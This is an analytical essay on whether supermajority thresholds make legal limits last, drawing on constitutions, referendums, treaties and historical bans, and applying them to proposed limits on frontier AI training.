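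Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend. They estimated how likely amendment was under each constitution's procedure, holding other conditions constant. A constitution well above average on that scale had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for one well below average. They argue that a president constrained by the constitution will amend it if that is easy and replace it if it isn't. Hugo Chávez replaced Venezuela's in 1999 when he could not use the normal amendment process.

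This creates a problem for anyone who wants to protect a single clause. On these figures, a clause that a strict procedure protected perfectly for as long as the constitution lasted would have a 13 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. Under a lenient procedure, the constitution would have a 70 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the clause would do better if its chance of escaping amendment were more than about 19 per cent (19 per cent of 70 is 13). The comparison is rough, since a new constitution may copy the clause from the old one. But replacement constitutions resemble their predecessors only moderately, while amended ones barely differ from the earlier version.

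The estimates also cover both democracies and dictatorships, and Tsebelis doubts that they describe both equally well. He notes that of the nine democracies with constitutions more than a century old, three (the United States, Canada and Austria) have strict amendment rules and six, including Norway and the Netherlands, have fairly lenient ones. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton recommend Norway's as a better model for a lasting constitution than the American one, because it is flexible. Amending it requires a two-thirds vote after an election, but a two-thirds rule is a weak barrier where the main parties regularly agree, and Norway's parliament has met it hundreds of times since 1814.

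### Close votes

*How long do policy changes matter* summarises the economist Zach Freitas-Groff's research on more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums after 1900. He largely avoids the selection problem by comparing policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed. A measure that gets 50.5 per cent of the vote has about as much support as one that gets 49.5 per cent, so a lasting difference between the two groups should come from the result itself.

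Among policies put to a referendum, just under 80 per cent of those that barely passed were in place a century later, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. Most of these referendums needed only a simple majority, so a policy can last a century without a high threshold or broad support. Freitas-Groff thinks the results last mainly because people stop paying attention once the vote is over. He found no sign that people came to like a policy because it had passed.

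He also looked separately at states that require a supermajority and found similar results. Repeal was slightly less common there, as we would expect if a higher threshold makes repeal harder, but he warns that the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

A limit on AI would probably be less durable than the average policy in his study. Policies that drew more news coverage before the vote, or directly affected more people, were less likely to persist. An AI company that couldn't fully use its data centre would have good reason to keep the issue in the news.

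### Five limits with high thresholds

The five limits below all required a large majority to adopt or undo, and they show several ways a threshold can hold or fail.

| Limit | Votes to adopt it | Votes to lift it or allow an exception | Years in force | How it ended or how governments got round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on commercial whaling | Three-quarters of members voting | Three-quarters to lift it; each government issues its own permits for scientific whaling | 44 since the vote, 40 since it took full effect | Still in force, but Norway objected and Japan left |
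| Ban on mining in Antarctica | Ratification by all 26 states that then had a vote on Antarctic affairs | Unanimity of the voting states; other procedures become available in 2048 | Nearly 29 | Still in force, and nobody has mined |
| Palau's restriction on nuclear materials | A referendum, with 78 per cent in favour in 1980 | 75 per cent of voters for an exception; a majority of voters, and majorities in three-quarters of the states, for an amendment | Nearly 12 before the amendment | Voters exempted an agreement with the United States in 1992 |
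| Germany's debt brake | Two-thirds of each chamber | Two-thirds of each chamber to amend it; a majority of the lower house to suspend it in an emergency | Nearly 16 before its loosening | Parliament suspended it for four years and loosened it in 2025 |
| US Prohibition | Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states | The same | Nearly 14 | Repeal in 1933 |

**Whaling.** In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that regulates the hunting of large whales, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Changing catch limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, so the moratorium passed with one vote to spare. Raising the limits again would require the same three-quarters majority.

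In 2006 pro-whaling countries won a vote, by 33 to 32, on a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. That coalition might have reopened commercial whaling if a simple majority could have changed the catch limits, but the three-quarters rule required 49 of the 65 votes. Opponents of whaling later regained their majority, and in September 2018 they defeated, by 41 votes to 27, Japan's plan to resume commercial hunting and let a simple majority change catch limits. The threshold mattered in 2006, but at least half the votes have supported the moratorium for most of the time it has existed.

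Countries that wanted to hunt whales had easier options than winning a three-quarters vote. A member can escape a new catch limit by objecting within a set period, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all did so. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, Japan after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland, which had not objected, left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

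After withdrawing its objection, Japan kept whaling under another exception in the treaty, which lets each government issue permits to kill whales for research without a vote by the other members. Japan killed thousands under such permits and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify as research, and Japan began a revised programme the next year. Three months after losing the 2018 vote, it announced that it would leave the commission. It has since stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and has hunted commercially in its own waters since July 2019. The voting rule that kept the moratorium in place probably helped push Japan, the moratorium's most determined opponent, to leave.

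The Madrid Protocol of 1991 bans all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. It took effect in January 1998, after all 26 states that had a vote on Antarctic affairs in 1991 had ratified it. Until 2048, changing the ban requires the agreement of every state with a vote, currently 29.

The ban on mining in Antarctica continues after 2048, though people often say it expires then. From that year, any voting state may call a review conference. An amendment would then need the support of a majority of the parties, including 20 of the original 26. All 26 would have to ratify it before it took effect. The ban would also have to stay until there was a binding system in force for deciding whether any mining was acceptable.

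But a state that wanted to mine might not need the consent of all 26. If a review conference adopts an amendment that does not take effect within three years, any party may leave the protocol with two years' notice. Twenty of the original states and a majority of all parties could therefore make withdrawal possible by adopting an amendment, even if one of the 26 refused to ratify it. With those delays, a state could leave by this route in about 2053 at the earliest. The United States insisted on the exit provision before it would sign.

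No party has tried to lift the ban, so nearly 29 years without mining are little evidence of how strong this threshold is. Thick ice covers almost all of the continent, and companies can extract the same minerals far more cheaply elsewhere. Russia has surveyed the surrounding seabed for signs of oil and gas, and says the work is scientific. If mining became profitable, countries would probably push the limits of the exception for research long before 2048.

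Palau provides the clearest evidence that a threshold can hold back a majority. When its constitution took effect in January 1981, the United States was administering the islands for the United Nations. The two governments negotiated a compact that would give Palau independence and hundreds of millions of dollars in aid. In return, Palau would admit American ships and aircraft, some of which might carry nuclear weapons. Under the constitution, admitting nuclear weapons required the approval of 75 per cent of voters.

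Palauans voted on the compact seven times between 1983 and 1990. Support ranged from about 61 to 73 per cent, and every vote fell short of 75 per cent. After the compact won 72 per cent in a 1986 vote, the president declared it approved, but Palau's Supreme Court ruled that it needed 75 per cent. In August 1987 voters agreed to lower the threshold, and the compact then won 73 per cent. Opponents challenged the lower threshold in court but dropped their case after facing threats and violence. They refiled it in 1988, and the court annulled the change because the government had not followed the amendment procedure.

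A valid amendment needed only a majority of the national vote and majorities in 12 of the 16 states. In November 1992, 62 per cent of voters approved an amendment that let a simple majority accept the compact. A year later, 68 per cent voted for the compact, a smaller share than in two of the failed votes. The amendment covered only the compact, so the nuclear clause remains in the constitution for other purposes.

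The 75 per cent rule delayed the compact for more than ten years because the courts enforced it against the president, even though a majority supported the compact and had strong financial reasons to do so. The rule eventually failed because changing it took a smaller majority than granting an exception to it.

**Germany's debt brake**, adopted in 2009, caps the federal government's borrowing at 0.35 per cent of national income a year, adjusted for booms and recessions. Changing it takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber of parliament. But a majority of the members of the lower house, the Bundestag, can suspend it in an emergency outside the government's control. The Bundestag suspended it for every year from 2020 to 2023, citing the pandemic and then the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

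Germany's debt brake was still binding in November 2023, when the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The argument over how to fill the budget gap helped bring down the governing coalition a year later.

In the February 2025 election, two parties that opposed the next government's borrowing plans won 216 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, five more than they needed to block an amendment. The Left objected to unlimited borrowing for the armed forces, and the Alternative for Germany to the extra debt. On 18 March, before the new Bundestag met, the outgoing one passed the amendment with more than 510 votes, when it needed 489. The upper chamber approved it three days later. The amendment exempted defence spending above 1 per cent of national income from the borrowing limit and allowed a separate €500 billion fund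 for infrastructure.

The two-thirds rule gave the Greens, whose votes the government needed, enough bargaining power to reserve €100 billion of that fund for climate projects. The rule didn't prevent the change, because the parties could choose whether the outgoing or the newly elected parliament voted on it. An AI clause with a two-thirds rule would have the same weakness unless it barred outgoing legislatures from amending it.

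Prohibition began in January 1920, when the Eighteenth Amendment's ban on making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks took effect. Opponents seemed to have little hope of repealing it, because repeal required another amendment, which is hard to adopt, and 46 of the 48 states had ratified this one. As late as 1930, its Senate sponsor, Morris Sheppard, joked that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

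The Depression strengthened the case for repealing Prohibition, because a legal drinks industry would create jobs and pay taxes. In March 1932 the House of Representatives still voted against taking up a repeal measure. The Democrats then won that year's election on a promise of repeal, and on 5 December the House voted 272 to 144 in favor, six votes short of the two-thirds needed. Congress passed a repeal amendment in February 1933 and asked for specially elected state conventions to ratify it, instead of the legislatures that had ratified Prohibition. The last state needed ratified it on 5 December 1933.

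Beer returned even sooner. The amendment banned "intoxicating" drinks but let Congress define the word, and a statute had set the limit at 0.5 per cent alcohol. In March 1933 Congress raised it to 3.2 per cent by an ordinary law, and bars were selling beer in April. Under the model AI clause, an ordinary law could not raise the limit, because that would take a two-thirds vote.

### Why the same kind of threshold bought ten years or one

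Supermajority rules delayed Palau's compact for more than ten years, but they delayed the end of Prohibition by only about one year after a majority of the House turned against it. Much of the difference comes from how fast opinion moved, because a repeal threshold holds back a majority only while support for repeal is between one half and the threshold. Support stayed in that range for a decade in Palau but for only a few months in the United States, where ratification took up most of the rest of the delay.

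If support for repeal grows by *r* percentage points a year, a threshold of *T* per cent delays repeal by (*T* − 50) / *r* years compared with a simple majority. With growth of two points a year, a two-thirds rule adds about eight years and a three-quarters rule adds twelve and a half. With growth of ten points a year, the two-thirds rule adds less than two years and the three-quarters rule adds two and a half. A rival's breakthrough or a recession might increase support for repealing limits on AI at the faster rate, and a catastrophe might reduce it just as fast.

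The calculation leaves out repeal attempts that opponents never made because they expected to lose. A party that knows it can't reach two-thirds may drop repeal from its programme, and the threshold's effect then doesn't appear in any voting record. Thresholds may therefore protect limits more than these cases suggest.

Demand for what was restricted probably mattered at least as much as the voting rule. The limits on commercial whaling and Antarctic mining have survived, but few countries still want to hunt whales commercially, and nobody has found a profitable way to mine Antarctica. Alcohol, public borrowing and American aid were all in high demand, and legislators or voters loosened or ended the limits on them within 16 years. Frontier AI belongs with this second group, because companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year to build it.

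In every case that came under real pressure, governments also looked for the easiest way past the limit. They issued research permits to kill whales, used an emergency vote to allow more borrowing in Germany, changed the definition of beer, and in Palau passed an amendment that needed fewer votes than the exception did.

These five limits are well-known cases chosen for their high thresholds, not a random sample, so they can't show how often such limits fail. A fair test of whether higher thresholds make limits last would also need similar limits with low thresholds, and this set includes none.

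Limits such as Prohibition and the 1982 whaling moratorium covered things that change far more slowly than AI. Beer had barely changed by the time it became legal again in 1933, and whales are as easy to recognise now as they were in 1982. Elkins and colleagues argue that a rigid constitution may suit a country where technology changes slowly but serve a country badly where it changes fast. Their example of an outdated text is Germany's constitution of 1871, which devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. A FLOP ceiling could be out of date within two or three years, even with the supermajority requirement that protects it still in place.

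But a limit on AI might not have to last as long as these did to be useful. MIRI estimates that China is about six months behind, so one extra year would be a long time in that race. A year could also be long enough to finish safety tests on a new model before a legislature voted on whether to permit it.

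## Do high thresholds stop limits from being adopted?

All the limits compared above, including Palau's nuclear clause and the whaling moratorium, passed. High thresholds may have stopped other limits that would have worked well, but those are harder to count because many never came to a vote.

### Why agreement gets harder

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which voting rule a person would choose for a group before knowing what it will decide. Requiring more members to agree reduces the expected harm from decisions that go against the person's wishes. This harm reaches zero under unanimity, because the person can veto any decision. But it also takes more time and effort to get more members to agree. If *C*(*N*) is the expected harm when *N* votes are required and *D*(*N*) is the time and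 effort of reaching agreement, the best rule is the *N* that minimizes *C*(*N*) + *D*(*N*).

Bargaining gets much harder as the required share of votes approaches unanimity. Under a simple majority, if one member asks too much for a vote, the others can turn to someone else. When they need nearly everyone, each member can hold out for a large share of the gains, and Buchanan and Tullock think a large group would then find agreement almost impossible.

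They would still accept near-unanimity where a decision could do people severe harm. Their example is zoning, where a landowner who wants to change the permitted use of a plot may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. A company that wants to train a dangerous model is in a similar position, so the theory gives a good reason for a high authorisation threshold. It gives a weaker reason for a high adoption threshold, which would protect companies from an unwise limit but leave everyone else exposed to what the companies do until a limit is adopted.

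The length of a treaty commitment matters as well as the number of parties. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models cooperation in two stages. States first bargain over the terms, each waiting for the other to give way, and then enforce the deal by threatening to stop cooperating if the other side cheats. If they expect to deal with each other for many years, each has less reason to cheat, because cheating puts all those years of cooperation at risk. But the terms will also apply for many years, so each side has more to gain by holding out for better ones.

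In one version of the model, neither side knows how much delay hurts the other, and the expected wait for a deal is (ln 8 − 1)/*r*, where *r* is the yearly rate at which governments discount future benefits. At a rate of 0.5 the wait is about two years, and at 0.1 it is about eleven. Fearon also finds that, for deals with an end date, states agree sooner on average when the gains from cooperating run out sooner. A five-year cap on AI training should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent one.

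Fearon doesn't claim that every long-term deal stalls. Compromise offers may shorten the wait, and scientific disagreement or domestic politics can delay a treaty however long it is meant to last. He also points out that states which expect a promise to be unenforceable may not bargain seriously, or may sign something vague. The cautious American and Chinese statements on AI could reflect doubt about enforcement rather than a struggle over terms.

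*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) explains why treaties that nearly every country joins tend to require little. Countries join voluntarily and can leave. The more a treaty demands, the more a country gains by staying out while others comply, and the heavier the punishment needed to keep it in. Punishment usually also hurts the countries that impose it, so governments may not believe a threat of heavy punishment. Negotiators who want every country to join therefore settle for weak obligations.

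An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each of 100 countries could make a cut that costs it 10 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If four countries make the cut, each gains 2 (12 minus 10). If one of them left, the other three would lose by continuing (9 minus 10) and would stop, so the one that left would lose its gain. All four therefore stay. With five members, each gains 5, but any one of them could gain 12 by leaving, because the other four would continue. The agreement therefore can't grow beyond four of the 100 countries. If the benefit doubles to 6, only two countries stay in the agreement, although the world now has far more to gain. Barrett likewise finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most.

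Barrett explains that if states can renegotiate, two sufficiently patient states can sustain full cooperation, but three or more may be unable to. That is an argument for starting with the United States and China, as the MIRI draft does.

The evidence that demanding duties reduce treaty membership is mixed. In *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, Bernauer and colleagues (2013) compared 211 global environmental treaties. Those with specific obligations attracted about 30 per cent fewer ratifications, other things equal. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no clear difference, though Bernauer and colleagues concede that most may have been too weak to deter anyone. Treaties that promised help to developing countries attracted about seven times as many ratifications. Giving members a veto over later decisions had no clear effect, so requiring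 unanimity to change an AI treaty may not attract more members.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a draft paper on the world trade system, notes that few comparisons between treaties have found the expected trade-off between deeper commitments and wider membership. It cites Gilligan's argument that there should be no trade-off when members can set their policies at different levels. A ban on superintelligence can't let members set different limits, because one country with a looser limit could build the system that the others fear. It could vary other duties, such as how much each member pays for inspections.

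### Article V of the US Constitution

Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block an amendment. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers, so if Congress leaves ratification to the legislatures, 13 of the 99 chambers can block an amendment if each is in a different state. Two-thirds of the states can also ask for a convention to propose amendments, but they have never done so.

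Americans have tried about 12,000 times to amend their constitution, according to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, and 27 attempts have succeeded, or about 0.2 per cent. That rate exaggerates the difficulty, because many proposals repeated earlier ones or were only symbolic. Congress has sent only 33 to the states, which ratified 27, but it had little reason to send proposals it expected them to reject. The pace has slowed, with fifteen amendments in the first third of the constitution's life, seven in the second and five in the third. The most recent was proposed in 1789 and ratified in 1992.

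The growth of the union may have made the rule stricter. The essay cites the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon's estimate that a threshold of about 62 per cent, or 31 states, would now be as demanding as three-quarters was originally. But if every state decided independently and had the same chance of ratifying, growth would make a popular amendment slightly easier to ratify and a contested one much harder. With an 80 per cent chance in each state, an amendment would have a 75 per cent chance of winning 10 states out of 13 and an 81 per cent chance of winning 38 out of 50. With a 70 per cent chance in each state, its chance of ratification would fall from 42 per cent to 22 per cent as the union grew.

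*Constitutional Amendments to Stop America's Authoritarian Turn Are Doable and Necessary*, a 2026 opinion piece in The UnPopulist, argues that slightly lower thresholds would change little, because any realistic rule would still require support from both parties. Some near misses suggest otherwise. Before its deadline, 35 states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex. That would have been enough under a two-thirds rule, though several of those states tried to withdraw their ratification. In 1997 a balanced budget amendment fell one vote short in the Senate, with 66 votes.

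### The nuclear test ban

Negotiators drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, recounts that the talks ended in August 1996 without unanimity after India refused to accept the text. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which did not need consensus and adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

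They could not avoid the entry-into-force condition in the same way. The treaty binds nobody until all 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, so each has a veto. *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) reports that 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by August 2026, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The nine states are the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. In 1999 the treaty got 48 of the 67 votes it needed in the US Senate. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023.

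The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, needed ratification by any 65 states and entered into force about four years after it opened for signature. Under that rule, the test ban treaty would have been in force by 2002, but it would not have bound the United States, China or India.

Nuclear testing has nevertheless almost stopped. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told the General Assembly that there had been more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has openly tested since.

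The treaty is only part of the reason for this restraint. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations on the treaty began. Both had learned enough from earlier tests to maintain their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory work. But the treaty gave other governments a standard to hold them to, and its organisation has built a worldwide network that detects explosions, though it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. The restraint remains fragile. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, The Korea Times reports.

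An AI treaty that never entered into force would probably achieve less than the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but no comparable instrument detects a training run. The main nuclear powers had also already done most of the testing they needed, whereas AI companies want larger training runs for each new generation of models.

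### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had a more flexible condition for entering into force. At least 11 states had to ratify the treaty, and together they had to account for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Governments agreed the text in September 1987, and the treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

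No small consumer could delay the protocol, and countries that stayed out faced restrictions on trade with its members. Barrett explains that this threat was believable because members worried that production would move to non-members, so restricting trade served their own interests. India resisted at first but joined in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the change, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The first duties were also modest. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and members only later decided to phase them out.

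A condition based on shares can still give one state a veto. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 ratifications, including industrial countries that had produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, refused to ratify. The other industrial countries had 64 per cent, so they could not reach 55 per cent without Russia's 17. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Buchanan and Tullock would have expected a hold-out to ask for such a concession. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after negotiators adopted it.

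An AI treaty could base its condition for entry into force on computing power instead of emissions. Suppose the United States had 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China had 15 per cent. With a two-thirds condition, the treaty could enter into force without China, and only a condition above 85 per cent would require both countries. Naming both as required parties would be simpler, and would give a veto only to states whose absence would defeat the treaty's purpose anyway. The MIRI draft's ban on selling AI chips to outsiders could then put pressure on other countries to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did.

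### What the polls would mean in votes

In the sponsors' poll on the Statement on Superintelligence, 64 per cent of Americans agreed with its position. If members of Congress split the same way, 278 representatives and 64 senators would support a limit.

| Route | Votes needed in the House | Votes needed in the Senate | What else it needs | Would 64 per cent in each chamber be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
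| Statute that the president signs | 218 | 60 to end debate | The president's signature | Yes |
| Statute over a veto | 290 | 67 | Nothing | No: 12 representatives and 3 senators short |
| Treaty | None | 67 | The president's agreement | No: 3 senators short |
| Constitutional amendment | 290 | 67 | Ratification by 38 states | No: 12 representatives and 3 senators short |

The table assumes that every member votes. While Trump opposes limits, a statute would need two-thirds of each chamber of Congress to override his veto. An amendment needs the same votes, and a president cannot veto it. The only additional requirement is ratification by 38 states, which may be easier than that number suggests because most states can ratify by a simple majority of each legislative chamber. A proposal with 64 per cent support in every state could win all 50, but one with the same national support would fail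 if it had little support in 13 states.

But polls are a poor guide to how legislators will vote. People who agree with a pollster's statement may not care much about it, and those who want to delay superintelligence may not want to ban it permanently. The UnPopulist cites a Pew survey in which 79 per cent of Americans favoured a maximum age for high office, yet Congress has not proposed an amendment. In 1968 about 80 per cent told Gallup they would replace the Electoral College with a direct vote for president. The House approved an amendment the next year by 338 votes to 70, but a minority of senators blocked it with a filibuster.

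Low thresholds don't guarantee adoption either. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60 per cent of Britons favoured banning AI smarter than humans. A bare majority of the House of Commons could pass such a ban, but ministers have not brought one forward.

### Comparing an easy route with a hard one

A model with invented numbers can show when a high threshold is worth the lower chance of adoption and the longer wait. Suppose Route A, an ordinary statute, has a 50 per cent chance of adoption, takes one year to pass and is then repealed at a rate of 0.2 a year. Route B, an entrenched limit, has a 10 per cent chance of adoption, takes four years to pass and is then repealed at a rate of 0.02 a year. Once adopted, the limit lasts an average of five years under Route A and 50 years under Route B.

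Let *p* be the chance of adoption, *d* the delay before adoption and *λ* the repeal rate. The chance that the limit is in force at a date *t* after the delay is

*p* × e^(−*λ*(*t* − *d*)).

Adding up these chances from adoption until a date *T* gives the expected number of years in force:

(*p*/*λ*) × (1 − e^(−*λ*(*T* − *d*))).

| Years from now | Expected years in force so far, Route A | Expected years in force so far, Route B | Chance of being in force, Route A | Chance of being in force, Route B |
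|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 8% | 9% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1% | 7% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Almost 0% | 4% |

Route B overtakes Route A near year 10 when judged by whether a limit is in force on a given date, but only near year 39 when judged by total time under a limit. The first measure is better for someone who expects superintelligence to become feasible at a particular time and wants a limit in place then. Total time is better for someone who wants to give researchers as many extra years as possible.

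Over a very long period, the expected total approaches *p*/*λ*, which is 2.5 years for Route A and 5 years for Route B. Entrenchment therefore raises the long-run total only if it reduces the repeal rate by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of adoption. Here it reduces the repeal rate by a factor of ten and the chance of adoption by a factor of five.

Small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. If Route B's chance of adoption were 20 per cent, its total would overtake Route A's near year 18 instead of year 39. If Route A's repeal rate were 0.1, Route B's total would never catch up. Nobody has good estimates of either number for AI, and the studies of constitutional amendment leave it uncertain how much, if at all, a threshold reduces repeal.

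In the model, both routes also lead to the same limit. In practice, a proposal that needs more votes may have to include more exceptions, as Barrett's argument about broad treaties would suggest. The model's repeal rate is constant, although a rival's breakthrough could raise it suddenly. The model also leaves out second attempts after a failure, and countries that leave or evade a limit without repealing it.

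### Making a limit easy to adopt and hard to repeal

One way to avoid the trade-off is to combine Route A's adoption threshold with Route B's repeal threshold. With a 50 per cent chance of adoption after a year and a repeal rate of 0.02, the model gives about 16 expected years in force over 50 years, far more than either route alone. But this is hard to do by statute in the United States or Britain, where the usual rule is that one legislature cannot bind the next.

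A ballot measure can impose a high threshold on a legislature without having to meet one itself. In 1978 Californians voted to add Proposition 13 to the state constitution. It capped property taxes and required a two-thirds vote in both chambers of the legislature to raise state taxes. The measure needed only a simple majority of voters, got about 65 per cent, and is still in force. Voters could repeal it by a simple majority, but in 2020 they narrowly rejected a proposal to loosen it for commercial property.

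Supporters of a limit on AI could use the same procedure in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, to require a two-thirds vote of the legislature for any training run above a stated size. Developers might challenge the measure as conflicting with federal law, move the work to another state, or pay for a campaign to repeal it at a later election.

Entrenching a limit (making it hard to repeal) can lose votes even if the adoption threshold stays low. Suppose a legislator thinks a proposed limit is as likely to be wise as mistaken. A wise limit would bring 3 points of benefit a year for ten years, while a mistaken one would do 4 points of harm a year until repeal. If repealing a mistaken limit takes two years, the legislator expects a gain of 11 points (half of 30, minus half of 8). If it takes ten years, the legislator expects a loss of 5. The legislator would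 therefore vote for the limit only if it were not entrenched, although both versions need 51 votes. The example leaves out the risk that a wise limit would also be repealed if repeal were easy, which is the reason for entrenching one.

A limit that passes easily may also have fewer defenders. Jide Nzelibe argues in *The Breakdown of International Treaties* that treaties are most vulnerable when governments adopted them without much conflict between groups at home, because there may be no interest groups that fought for the treaty and are ready to defend it when later politicians attack it. If he is right, an adoption threshold low enough to avoid a fight could raise the risk of repeal.

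Entrenchment can help adoption when it protects something that the reluctant side wants. Until 1808, Article V barred any amendment to two clauses of the US Constitution, one of which stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. Southern delegates had refused to join the union unless the trade was protected. Congress banned imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The bargain protected an atrocity, but an AI treaty could use a similar structure for a better purpose. It could entrench the ceiling on training and also bar any majority, for a fixed number of years, from forbidding models below a stated size. Companies and governments that feared a gradual ban on all AI would then have less reason to oppose the treaty.

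### Bringing a treaty into force in stages

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, avoided the problem that later kept the test ban from entering into force. Its conditions for entry into force included ratification by every state in the region, but any state could waive those conditions for itself and be bound at once. Most did, so the treaty was in force among them decades before Cuba became the last state to ratify it, in 2002.

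An AI treaty could work in a similar way. Willing countries could begin declaring their chips and admitting inspectors as soon as five of them had ratified, while the cap on training would take effect only once both the United States and China had joined. Inspectors would gain experience, and the two leading countries could see how the system worked before it restricted them. But they might be content for the treaty to stay at the first stage, particularly if they could learn from it where everyone else's chips were.

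Some theoretical work supports starting small. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models treaties whose membership changes over time, and finds that a small founding group can grow large if its members cooperate only partly. The resulting agreements are broad, shallow and short-lived, yet they leave countries better off than narrow, demanding ones that last longer. Starting small may suit climate change, where every tonne of emissions avoided does some good, but it suits superintelligence less well because a treaty that slowed most developers without slowing the leading one might achieve very little.

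### Passing a statute first and entrenching it later

Supporters could also take Route A now and pursue Route B while the statute is in force. If neither effort affected the other, the chance that at least one limit was in force would be about 30 per cent at year 5, compared with 22 per cent for the statute alone. At year 20 it would be about 8 per cent, only slightly higher than for the entrenched limit alone.

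After the Civil War, Congress protected civil rights first by statute and then by constitutional amendment. In April 1866 it passed a Civil Rights Act that gave formerly enslaved people citizenship and equal rights in matters such as property and contracts. Supporters worried that courts might strike the act down or that a later Congress might repeal it. Two months later Congress approved the Fourteenth Amendment, which put the act's main principles into the constitution, and the states completed ratification in 1868. But the conditions were exceptional, because most of the defeated Southern states had no seats in Congress when it voted, and Congress then made ratification a condition of readmission.

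State laws can also prepare the way for a constitutional amendment. The UnPopulist notes that the Progressive Era amendments followed decades of pressure and often built on reforms that states had tried first. A few years of state or federal limits on AI training could show whether regulators can measure compute reliably and how companies try to avoid the rules. Drafters could then correct the definitions before putting them in a constitution, where they would be hard to change.

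But a successful statute can remove the reason to entrench it. In 1924, after the Supreme Court had struck down two federal laws against child labour, Congress sent the states an amendment that would have allowed such laws. Twenty-eight states ratified it, but it needed 36. In 1938 Congress passed another statute restricting child labour, and the court upheld it in 1941. The campaign for the amendment faded, and the federal limits on child labour still rest on a statute that Congress could repeal.

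## Can a limit be left or outgrown without being repealed?

A repeal threshold makes repeal harder to pass, but it doesn't stop a country from leaving a treaty, as Japan left the whaling commission, or a president from declining to enforce a law. A limit can also erode, losing its effect while its text stays the same. Caps on training compute are especially prone to this because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations.

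A government that no longer wants to obey a treaty can exit by lawfully withdrawing, while the treaty continues to bind the other members. It can also suspend some of its duties for a time while remaining a member, or cheat by breaking the rules while claiming to keep them. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that a country that has left is still responsible for any breach it committed before its notice period ended. An attempt to leave without meeting the treaty's conditions has no legal effect, so the country remains a party.

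### Withdrawal clauses

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found withdrawal clauses in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties from the UN's treaty collection. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that almost all the human rights treaties in the sample had one, but fewer than half of the security treaties did. Most of the sampled treaties had only two parties, and an earlier survey found such clauses in nearly 90 per cent of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971. The 60 per cent figure may therefore understate how common these clauses are in treaties that many countries join.

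The usual treaty withdrawal clause requires six or 12 months' notice but no explanation. Finke recommends four months for an AI treaty, which would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties where a member could gain by cheating while the others complied. They found longer waiting periods, the years that must pass before anyone may leave, where governments feared they would later be tempted to break their own promises. A cap on AI training has both problems, so on this pattern its drafters would choose a long notice period and a waiting period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) describes a theory that long notice may also help a treaty attract members by reducing the incentive to free-ride.

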